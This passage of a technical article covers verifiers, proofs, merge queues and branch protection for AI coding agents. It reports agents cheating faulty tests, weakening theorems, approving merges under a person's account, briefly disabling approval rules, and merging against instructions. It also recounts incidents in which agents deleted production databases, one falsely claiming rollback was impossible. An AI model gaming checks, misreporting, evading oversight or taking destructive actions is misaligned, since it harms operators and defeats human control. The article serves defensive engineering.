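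When the agent reports that it has finished, an ordinary program outside the agent runs the verifier on the agent's branch. Tagliabue and Greco call this program the outer loop. Only a branch that passes can be merged. In a companion paper by Tagliabue and colleagues, the engineer registers the verifier with the platform when assigning the task, and a person confirms the merge after the branch passes.

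The prototype can call models from OpenAI, Anthropic and TogetherAI, and switching between them requires changing one setting. Success rates, token use and the number of tool calls varied greatly between models, but Tagliabue and Greco don't report the figures because they aimed to show feasibility rather than provide a benchmark. The two models they name, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, are more than a year old.

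The prototype also provides little evidence about verifiers. A version clash makes the pipeline crash, so a repair that runs is probably right. A fault that produces plausible but wrong numbers would be a harder test, and the paper doesn't include one.

### A verifier for the taxi totals

Suppose table B holds one day's fares by pickup neighbourhood. This verifier compares the agent's version with the last one in production (`first_row` stands for a function that runs a query on a given branch or commit):

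```python
SUMMARY = """
  SELECT COUNT(*) AS areas,
         SUM(CASE WHEN neighbourhood IS NULL
                    OR total_fare IS NULL
                  THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) AS missing,
         SUM(total_fare) AS fares
  FROM B
"""
```

def verify(candidate, previous):
    new = first_row(SUMMARY, ref=candidate)
    old = first_row(SUMMARY, ref=previous)
    return (0.95 <= new["areas"] / old["areas"] <= 1.05
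            and new["missing"] == 0
            and 0.80 <= new["fares"] / old["fares"] <= 1.20)
```

The verifier accepts a change only if the number of neighbourhoods changes by at most 5%, the total fares change by at most 20%, and no value is missing. It rejects the agent that doubles every fare, because that roughly doubles the total. If the previous table is empty, the division fails with an error, so the program that calls the verifier has to treat any error as a rejection.

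Now suppose the agent groups the fares by drop-off neighbourhood instead. With invented figures for a city of three neighbourhoods, the tables could look like this:

| Neighbourhood | Monday's B | Correct B for Tuesday | Agent's B for Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airport** | $900,000 | $920,000 | $310,000 |
| **Midtown** | $1,450,000 | $1,450,000 | $1,700,000 |
| **Upper East Side** | $600,000 | $630,000 | $990,000 |
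| **Total** | $2,950,000 | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |

The agent's table passes the check because it has three rows, no missing values, and a total 1.7% above Monday's. The total is exactly right, since every trip has one fare and one drop-off neighbourhood. Comparing each neighbourhood's total with Monday's would expose the error, because the airport's fares fall by two thirds.

The 20% tolerance also lets losses accumulate. If an agent's change loses 15% of the fares, it passes, and the smaller total becomes the standard for the next comparison. After five such changes, only 44% of the fares are left (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). A second comparison against a fixed reference prevents this.

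### How many accepted changes are wrong

Let p be the share of proposed changes that are right, a the probability that the verifier accepts a right one, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted changes that are wrong is

```
(1 − p) × b / ( p × a + (1 − p) × b )
```

Suppose 80% of proposals are right, and the verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 760 right ones and 20 wrong ones reach production, so about 2.6% of accepted changes are wrong. Without the verifier, 200 wrong ones would reach production.

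The share of accepted changes that are wrong depends heavily on how often the agent is right. If only 20% of its proposals are right, the same verifier accepts 190 right ones and 80 wrong ones, so 30% of the accepted changes are wrong. A verifier that is good enough for routine repairs may therefore be inadequate for hard ones, where the agent is wrong more often.

Retries make this worse. On a task that the agent cannot solve, each try has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. With ten independent tries, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The last column of the table assumes that the agent always solves 80% of its tasks and never solves the rest:

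| Tries allowed | Chance that a wrong answer passes on an unsolvable task | Share of accepted changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 27% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 65% | 14% |

Real tries are rarely independent. An agent that keeps misunderstanding the task in the same way produces similar tables, and the verifier will tend to reject them all or accept the first, which lowers the risk of eventually accepting a wrong one. But if the agent learns why each table failed and adjusts the next one until it passes, the risk can be higher than if the tries were independent. A limit on tries should therefore apply to the whole task, so that starting a new agent doesn't reset the count.

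To estimate b, a team can give the verifier tables with deliberate errors. If the verifier rejects all 30 of 30 tables, b is below about 10% with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of error the team thought of.

### Tests, properties, comparisons and proofs

A verifier can use several kinds of evidence. For the taxi pipeline's second step, which turns A into B, they could look like this:

| Evidence | Example | What it covers | What it can miss |
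|---|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Three invented trips produce the expected totals | Those three trips | Errors on any other input |
| **Property check** | For thousands of random versions of A, the fares in B add up to the fares in A | The generated inputs | Fares in the wrong neighbourhood |
| **Comparison with old output** | The repaired pipeline reproduces Monday's B from Monday's trips | Every row of Monday's B | Errors that the old version also made |
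| **Machine-checked proof** | For every possible A, the fares in B add up to the fares in A | All inputs within the proof's model | Fares in the wrong neighbourhood |

The proof establishes the statement for all inputs, while the property check tests it on a sample. Neither catches the agent that groups by drop-off neighbourhood, because the statement doesn't mention neighbourhoods.

For the version clash, the best check is to compare the new output with the old. New package versions shouldn't change any total, and Bauplan keeps the commit that Monday's run started from. The verifier can run the repaired pipeline on that commit and require it to produce the same B, apart from tiny rounding differences. This would catch the grouping error. This check doesn't help when the change is supposed to alter the results.

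Comparison also scales well. In work by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python. It gave the same result as the standard interpreter on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian technology news site OpenNET. The roughly 850 programs that gave different results were known edge cases.

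Agents can also propose the properties. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that infers properties that should always hold for a piece of code, then tests them on generated inputs. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and pandas, which are all far more heavily tested than a typical company pipeline. The researchers checked the findings by hand, which is necessary because an inferred property may be wrong.

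Tests that an agent writes for its own change deserve particular suspicion. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow software. Only one fix in nine included a performance test, and in most fixes the merged tests also passed on the old, slow code. Such a test provides no evidence that the fix works. A verifier can catch such tests with little extra work by first running each new test on the old code and requiring it to fail.

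### Patches that pass their tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source projects and automated tests grade the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, and many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Some patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem.

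METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor would. The result is more useful for judging the tests. These projects have experienced maintainers and large test suites, yet passing the tests was weak evidence that a patch was good enough to merge. A company with a dozen tests should expect a pass to be even weaker evidence.

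In practice, tests stop many bad changes before anyone has to judge them. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 fixes proposed by five coding agents. Projects merged many of them but closed or left open a substantial share, often because tests failed or the fix was incomplete.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about twenty person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

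The method starts from fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs to make it crash. Many libraries already have fuzz harnesses, short programs that pass such an input to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how Anthropic and Theorem turned harnesses into proofs:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
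2. Software generates the theorem automatically. It states that this program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The last step lets an agent cheat, since a program that does nothing never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches during the work, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

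The result covers 239 harnesses, each of which ends normally, without memory errors or failed assertions, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The theorems apply to single-threaded programs on a formal model of Linux and a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Anthropic has published the theorems that Claude could not prove.

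A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but nobody has to read it, because Rocq checks it. People do have to examine the harness, the theorem and the model of the machine. The ratio of proof to code is similar in other projects. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which describes how agents helped verify a small teaching kernel called xv6, reports 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code.

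The restriction to RISC-V is already loosening. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the processor type in most servers.

### What a checked proof can miss

The theorem covers only the way the harness calls the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The harness reads once, and the proof that it never crashes is correct. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end, because the library compares the request with the full 64 bytes instead of the 24 that remain.

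One remedy is a harness that can turn its input into any permitted sequence of library calls, so that a proof about the harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. Such harnesses exist for 29 libraries, but the proofs are still open challenges, and they are harder because the sequences can be arbitrarily long.

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Software that breaks its intended rules often runs without any visible failure, which is why Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as hard for automated tools to detect. The doubled fares are a logic bug, and a pipeline proven never to crash could still produce them.

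The theorem itself can also be worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to translate a false statement into formal language. The statement was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the correct value is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the false statement becomes provable. An agent whose goal is a finished proof has a reason to weaken theorems in this way.

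Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but other studies they cite support the warning. In one, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% expressed what they were supposed to. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof for liblzma, a compression library. People decided on the models and specifications themselves, agents wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked the result.

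A full proof of the taxi pipeline is unrealistic for now because it would have to cover pandas and everything pandas depends on. Proofs make more sense for small components that every change relies on, such as the code that merges branches.

### Agents that game the check

A faulty verifier can reward cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

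Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. Other agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents also cheated more when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

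Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments also covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the percentages don't apply directly to other work.

This situation can easily arise in a data pipeline. When a snowstorm stops most taxis and fares really do fall by 40%, the verifier above rejects the correct table. Only false tables pass, so an agent told to get the run accepted could carry over some of Monday's trips or scale up the fares. A function that returns only true or false can't report that the check is wrong, so the outer loop should let the agent stop and send the case to a person.

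Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the taxi pipeline, the agent could check the three conditions above itself, while the verifier also recalculates the results for a few randomly chosen neighbourhoods directly from the trips. If a hidden check fails, the agent should learn only that its table was wrong. Detailed error messages would help an honest agent, but over several tries they would also reveal the hidden check.

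### Keep the verifier out of the agent's reach

If the verifier is a file in the project folder, an agent can make its table pass by changing the tolerance from 1.20 to 2.50. An agent that has to fix a failing run may well conclude in good faith that the tolerance is too strict, and sometimes it will be right. But even then the agent is approving its own work, and there is no longer a guarantee that every table passes the engineer's tests before it reaches production.

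Write-protecting the file is not enough, because the verifier relies on other things that the agent may be able to change:

| What the agent could do | How to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Change the old table that the verifier uses for comparison | Read it from a production commit recorded before the agent started |
| Change a library or settings file that the verifier loads | Keep the verifier's code and packages outside the project |
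| Change the branch after the verifier has passed it | Verify a specific commit and merge that same commit |
| Interfere with the verifier while it runs the agent's code | Run that code in a separate sandbox and judge only its output |

Tagliabue and Greco's verifiers use the same platform operations as the agents, which avoids differences between the agent's environment and the verifier's. The verifier still needs its own key, with permissions that the agent lacks.

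Sometimes the conditions have to change. If the city redraws its taxi zones, the number of neighbourhoods may rise by more than 5%, and the verifier will then reject every correct table until someone changes the limit. The agent can propose a new limit, but a person should approve it as a separate change before the verifier runs on the agent's table. If the limit and the table arrive together, a reviewer can easily mistake the new limit for a routine part of the repair.

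## Merge changes that agents made in parallel

Suppose a company's budget has two lines, 40 for taxis and 45 for hotels, and the total may not exceed 100. Two agents work on separate branches. One raises the taxi line to 55, and the other raises the hotel line to 60:

| State | Taxis | Hotels | Total | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Production** | 40 | 45 | 85 | Accepts |
| **First agent's branch** | 55 | 45 | 100 | Accepts |
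| **Second agent's branch** | 40 | 60 | 100 | Accepts |
| **Both merged** | 55 | 60 | 115 | Would reject |

Each agent followed the rule, and each branch passed. If the two lines are in separate files, the merge tool reports no conflict. Database engineers call this problem write skew. Bauplan's low rate of detected merge conflicts doesn't include such cases.

The same thing happens with code. Suppose production has a function that returns a trip's fare in dollars. One agent changes the unit to cents and corrects every existing use of the function. Meanwhile, another agent adds a new function in a different file:

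```python
# First agent's branch, fares.py
def trip_fare(trip):
    return round(trip.fare * 100)      # now in cents

# Second agent's branch, review.py
def needs_review(trip):
    return trip_fare(trip) > 200       # expects dollars
```

The second agent's `needs_review` function is meant to flag fares above $200. After the merge, it flags every fare above $2. The first agent couldn't have corrected the function because it didn't exist on that agent's branch.

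### The check has to run on the merged result

Let P be production, let a and b be the two changes, and let V be the verifier. In the budget example:

```
V(P + a)      accepts
V(P + b)      accepts
V(P + a + b)  rejects
```

A verifier's decision applies only to the state it examined. Once a is in production, merging b produces P + a + b, which the verifier has never examined. A safe merge therefore takes three steps:

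1. A program combines the change with the current version of production.
2. The verifier checks the combined version.
3. The program makes that version the new production, but only if production has not changed since the first step. Otherwise it starts again.

If production starts in a state that passes, every later state has passed too. The last step is the same compare-and-swap that Iceberg uses to replace a table. In the budget example, the second agent to finish gets a rejection and has to plan again with the money that is left.

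The rule helps only if the verifier can detect the fault. Suppose the second agent wrote a test to check that a $30 trip needs no review. In the merged code, the fare is 3,000 cents, so the test fails, as it should. But if the test replaces `trip_fare` with a stand-in that always returns 30, it still passes on the merged code.

### The arithmetic of merge queues

On GitHub, people and agents propose changes as pull requests, which are requests to merge one branch into another, usually one called main. A merge queue is a program that takes approved pull requests in order and carries out the three steps above for each. By 2023, GitHub had moved all its repositories for production services to a merge queue (GitHub, 2024).

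If the check takes ten minutes and the queue tests one change at a time, it can merge at most six changes an hour. Testing several changes together is faster as long as they all pass. If each change fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, a batch of eight passes whole with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. When a batch fails, the queue has to find the culprit. The table assumes that it then tests the changes one by one, adding each to those already accepted:

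| Batch size | Batch passes whole | Average checks per batch | Changes processed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 81% | 1.7 | 14 |
| 8 | 66% | 3.7 | 13 |
| 16 | 44% | 10.0 | 10 |
| 32 | 19% | 26.8 | 7 |

Beyond a few changes, larger batches slow the queue down. Splitting a failed batch into halves instead of single changes raises the rate for batches of eight slightly, to about 15 changes an hour. Reducing failures helps more. If only 1% of changes fail, batches of eight pass 92% of the time, and the queue processes about 30 changes an hour. It is therefore worth testing each branch before it joins the queue and repairing tests that fail at random. Batches also add waiting time. Trunk, which sells a merge queue, points out that changes wait until a batch is full unless the queue has a time limit.

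A queue can also run checks in parallel. It tests the first change on main, the second on main plus the first, and so on. If the first fails, the later checks must restart without it. Parallel checks need more machines, and capacity can run out. *Worse Together* (2026), which tests teams of agents, includes a scenario where four pull requests need 130 minutes on a shared test machine but only 105 remain before a release. The best plan merges three and drops the fourth. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) reports that running every performance test on every commit would overwhelm Mozilla's available machines, so Mozilla tests commits in batches and runs only some of the tests.

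Agents can produce far more changes than such a queue can handle. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. With ten-minute checks run one after another, 30,000 changes a day would require batches of about 208 changes. If each change had a 5% chance of failing, a batch of that size would almost never pass. With a 0.1% chance, it would pass 81% of the time.

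Some teams have stopped requiring a passing check for every change. *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* discusses a programmer who lands about 150 commits at once and diagnoses failures afterwards. Danjou, who wrote it for the merge-queue vendor Mergify, agrees that one check per commit becomes impossible when commits arrive faster than checks can run, but objects that a large batch loses the intent behind each change. Anthropic now runs its automated tests after merging and before deployment, as Manji notes in *Who Approved This?* (2026). Testing after merging can be safe for code, because a broken main branch harms no users until someone deploys it, but it would not be safe for the taxi pipeline, where readers see the new tables as soon as the platform merges them.

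### Conflicts that pass the tests

In *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well queues handle changes that interact. They wrote 581 pull requests for 18 real software projects. Some conflict with each other, some depend on others, and some work only as a group. The projects' public tests miss 12% to 42% of these relations, depending on the project, but hidden tests detect them.

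An ordinary merge queue that relied on the public tests never produced a safe result for a whole project. It also rejected useful changes. If two changes work only together, a queue that tests them one at a time rejects both. In the dollars-and-cents example, this would happen if one pull request changed the function and another changed the code that uses it. Such changes belong in one pull request.

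Six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, then planned the merges themselves. The models found a largest possible safe set of changes and merged exactly that set in only 8 of 324 runs, and 226 runs ended with an unsafe merge. The models scored much higher when the researchers told them how the changes were related, so much of the difficulty was probably in noticing those relations. Stronger models have appeared since. Xiong and colleagues chose the mix of conflicts deliberately, so these rates don't show how often merges go wrong in ordinary queues.

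### Proving that a merge adds no new behaviour

Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018), in *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges*, went beyond tests with a tool called SafeMerge. A three-way merge combines two edited versions of a program, A and B, by comparing both with the original, O. SafeMerge tries to prove that the merged program M satisfies these conditions for every input and every output value:

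- If A's value differs from O's, M gives A's value.
- If B's value differs from O's, M gives B's value.
- If neither differs from O's, all four programs give the same value.

For example, two developers may fix the same bug by adding 1 to x in different places. A text-based merge keeps both lines and adds 2. The original program returned 0 and both developers' versions return 1, so the merged program should also return 1. Because it returns 2, SafeMerge reports a conflict.

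The tool first separates the code that all four versions share from the places where they differ. It analyses the differences in detail but treats shared code as an unknown function that gives equal results for equal inputs, which keeps the proof small even when the program is long. A solver then determines whether the conditions follow.

Sousa and colleagues tested SafeMerge on 52 merges from nine popular Java projects. It proved 39 of them free of conflicts, taking half a second on average. Of its warnings about the other 13, 11 were real conflicts under the definition and 2 were false alarms. Not every real conflict was a bug, since a developer may have discarded a colleague's change on purpose.

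The definition depends on which values count as outputs. If a program returns only the two budget lines, the merged budget satisfies all the conditions, because each line has the value its agent set. If the program also returns the total, SafeMerge should report a conflict, because the first agent changed the total from 85 to 100, so the merged total should also be 100, but it is 115. The rule that the total may not exceed 100 is therefore still needed, even with a proof that the merge is clean.

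The prototype also analysed only the class that contained the changed method and assumed that methods in other classes stayed the same, so its guarantee wouldn't cover the dollars-and-cents error if the two functions were in different classes. It didn't support exceptions, concurrency or renamed methods.

Xiong and colleagues cite two later program-merging tools that take other approaches. MCon4J (2022) generates tests that reveal conflicts in a merge, and DeepMerge (2023) trains a model to produce the merged code. They may be useful where a proof isn't feasible, but neither gives a guarantee. For most teams, the practical choice is to run the ordinary verifier on the merged result.

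### Who approved the change

Many companies also require a person other than the author to approve each change. Manji studied how this requirement worked at Bashi AI, a three-engineer London startup preparing for a security audit. Manji, the technical lead, directed many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through a personal GitHub account. Agents were involved in at least 657 of the 786 pull requests merged between July and October 2026, judging by explicit markers and the accounts that opened the pull requests.

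From 3 October, GitHub required every merge into main to have a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges in the following two weeks, not counting automatic dependency updates, met both requirements for the exact commit that entered main. But 71 of them (27%) relied only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji, the technical lead. In 57 of the 71, agents had also worked on the change.

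Manji made some of the decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which was which, so an auditor cannot now tell who made each one.

Some approvals applied to an earlier version of the change than the one merged. On 14 October, an engineer approved a stack of eight pull requests that agents had prepared, each building on the branch below it. An agent then merged the upper seven downwards, one after another, in 58 seconds. Each merge added new commits to the branch below, so six of the seven merges relied on an approval of an older commit. The checks on the new commits didn't start until 8 to 11 minutes later.

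GitHub allowed these merges because the company protected only the main and production branches. When the combined change reached main, GitHub cancelled the old approval and required a new one and a passing check. Nobody can tell whether the engineer examined the 1,325 combined lines as carefully as the separate parts.

Agents had also changed the protection before October. On 29 September, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Two days later, a merge script read GitHub's combined status instead of the required check and recorded four merges as passing, although the check had failed on three and had not started on the fourth. Written instructions were a weak defence, as in August an agent told only to research and report merged two pull requests.

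GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counts a human reviewer's conditional approval as an ordinary one. One engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure, and both were merged without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should request changes instead of approving.

The study covers one small company, and Manji both ran the agents and wrote the study. The weaknesses can occur wherever agents use people's accounts, but the percentages may be very different elsewhere.

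### How agents' pull requests compare with people's

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides an early baseline from 567 pull requests made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Open-source projects accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar pull requests that the same developers made without the agent. Of the accepted pull requests, 54.9% of the agents' and 58.5% of the humans' needed no changes. Projects often rejected agents' work for reasons other than faulty code, such as the size of the pull request or the existence of a better alternative. Agents were also more likely to combine several purposes in one pull request (39.9% compared with 12.2%), which makes a change harder to review. Today's agents are much stronger, and acceptance does not prove that a change is correct.

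In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) matched 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same projects and compared the evidence that came with each change, such as a unit test for new logic. The agents' changes lacked such evidence less often than the human ones in all four categories measured, the opposite of what Dautovi and Wu expected. For unit tests, evidence was missing in 42.3% of the agents' changes and 48.4% of the human ones.

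But the measurement was unreliable. A language model judged three of the categories, and a fixed rule judged unit tests. Before the study, Dautovi and Wu had required 80% agreement with human labels, but agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. The two human raters hardly agreed with each other either. After adjustment for size, linked issues and included tests, the agents' advantage disappeared in unit tests but remained in the three categories the model judged. Dautovi and Wu conclude that the model's judgements partly reflect how a pull request is presented. The study therefore doesn't show that agents test their work better, but it is a useful warning for anyone who lets a model review descriptions written by another model.

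Mergify's *Inside the Trenches of CI/CD* reports that across 153,000 merges by 160 teams, AI-assisted pull requests broke main about half as often as others. Mergify sells a merge queue, and the two groups of pull requests may have involved different kinds of work, so the figure doesn't justify checking agents' changes less. In the same data, main broke up to 16 times as often in larger teams, as one would expect if many problems come from changes made in parallel.

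### The review bottleneck

Reviewing each of Anthropic's 30,000 daily changes for five minutes would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 people working eight-hour days. Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the company's merged code, while human engineers are responsible for final approval. According to Manji, the engineers review the intent of a change rather than every line.

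*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents submit better evidence by delivering a "Merge-Readiness Pack" with each change, which a person answers with a recorded decision. For the taxi pipeline, the pack could contain the verifier's result on the merged tables and the old and new totals for each neighbourhood. The proposal has no test results yet. An agent that assembles its own evidence can leave out whatever looks bad, so a fixed program should produce the figures and the agent should only explain them.

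Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, propose that projects rewrite outsiders' contributions instead of merging their code. Agents use the outsider's code, its tests and the record of how it was developed to describe the need and the solution, and a person confirms the description. If the project wants the change, its own agent writes new code under the project's rules. This prevents malicious code from entering directly, though an instruction planted in the description could still mislead the project's agent.

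The method adds several stages, including an ordinary review of the new code, and Zhang and Sun consider it too heavy for small fixes. They tried it on seven pull requests that projects had already merged, which shows that the steps are feasible but not that they save time.

Cloudflare has run an automated reviewer on tens of thousands of changes. The reviewer approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems. Vercel, a web-hosting company, reports in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that an agent reviews and merges most of the 400 or more weekly pull requests in one large repository. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

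### Whether agents should approve changes

Agent approval is easiest to justify where human approval adds little. One Bashi AI engineer said that reapproving an unchanged pull request after a routine update was "close to zero effort". The engineers didn't read every line of agents' work, and one relied on review agents to do so. An agent can examine every line of every change without getting tired, and a fast decision gives other merges less time to make the change outdated.

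But Vercel's merge times measure only speed. An agent that reviews another agent's work may share its blind spots. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of faults independently will both miss only 1%, but if they run on the same model and miss the same faults, the second review catches no additional faults. The author of a change can also plant text in it that misleads the reviewer. Model judgements can be unstable too. When Dautovi and Wu reran their judge on identical pull requests, a quarter of its classifications changed.

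Both engineers at Bashi AI found that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One of them found a test that failed in three of five runs, although the official check had passed. An agent can also do this kind of testing, which is probably a better use of a review agent than a second reading of the code.

It seems reasonable to let agents block any change, since a wrong objection only causes a delay. They should approve only changes whose damage the other safeguards can limit, such as corrections to documentation or code on a branch that nobody uses. A fixed program should check which files a change touches to decide whether it qualifies. A person should approve database migrations and any changes to permissions, the verifier or the merge rules.

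### A checklist for branch protection

Branch protection is the set of conditions that GitHub enforces before a merge. These settings are adapted from Manji's recommendations and the rules already in place at Bashi AI:

| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| ☐ Give agents their own accounts, without administrator rights | Agents approving as a person or switching off protection |
| ☐ Require approval from a code owner, and list only people as owners | Agents' approvals counting towards the requirement |
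| ☐ Cancel approvals when someone adds commits | Merging a version that nobody approved |
| ☐ Require someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest commits | Approving one's own late changes |
| ☐ Require a specific check by name, and use a merge queue | Merging a combination that has not passed |
| ☐ Apply the rules to administrators | Exceptions for the most powerful accounts |
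| ☐ Protect intermediate branches if their merges need evidence | Unchecked merges within a stack |
| ☐ Let only people change these settings, and log every change | Brief exceptions that leave no trace |

A rule that only people may approve changes doesn't work if an agent is logged in as a person, so agents first need separate accounts. Those accounts aren't enough by themselves, because on GitHub an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews.

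Cancelling old approvals creates extra work when branches need frequent updates. At Bashi AI, merging main into a branch to update it caused 29 of 106 approval cancellations. A merge queue avoids many of these updates because it tests the branch's changes together with main on a temporary branch.

Manji's team had not yet adopted separate accounts, the code-owner rule or the merge queue when the study ended, so there is no evidence from this company of how well they work. A program can at least detect failures afterward by checking GitHub's records. For each merge, it confirms that someone other than the author had approved the final commit and that the required check had passed on it before the merge. For Bashi AI's 786 pull requests, this took about a thousand read-only requests, few enough to run regularly. It would have found the merges made while protection was off, but not the 71 that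 an agent approved under a person's name.

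## Test the safeguards against real incidents and failure drills

The approval rule at Bashi AI was off for only ten seconds, so anyone who checked the settings before or afterwards would have seen the rule turned on. Teams usually discover such gaps through an incident, unless they cause failures on purpose first.

### Replit's agent and a production database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs the code. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, but the agent deleted the app's database of business contacts. Tom's Hardware reports that the deleted records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

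The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he later posted that it had worked (LatestLY). Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Most likely, Lemkin used the rollback function that Replit had built.

No software enforced the freeze, and an agent working on the development version could write to the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating the two databases and announcing a planning mode in which the agent cannot change code.

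### PocketOS and its backups

PocketOS makes the software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. In April 2026, it had a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, working in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account:

1. The agent found that a credential did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume.
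2. It searched unrelated files and found a token for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS.
3. It sent Railway a single request with that token, and Railway deleted the production volume.

The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups disappeared too. The next morning, people came to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April post that Tom's Hardware reproduces.

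Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but its API performed them immediately. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the request also made the backups look unavailable, although the company keeps separate copies for disaster recovery. Railway has since applied the same delay to API deletions and backup deletions.

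Crane created the token to manage web domains and writes that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could delete production data.

Some press reports get details wrong. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model. Many reports date the deletion to Friday, 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the date as 24 April, which fits Crane's account.

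### A live database used as a disposable one

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer's Reddit post. In July 2026, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands without approval.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, which it empties before replaying the project's migrations. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

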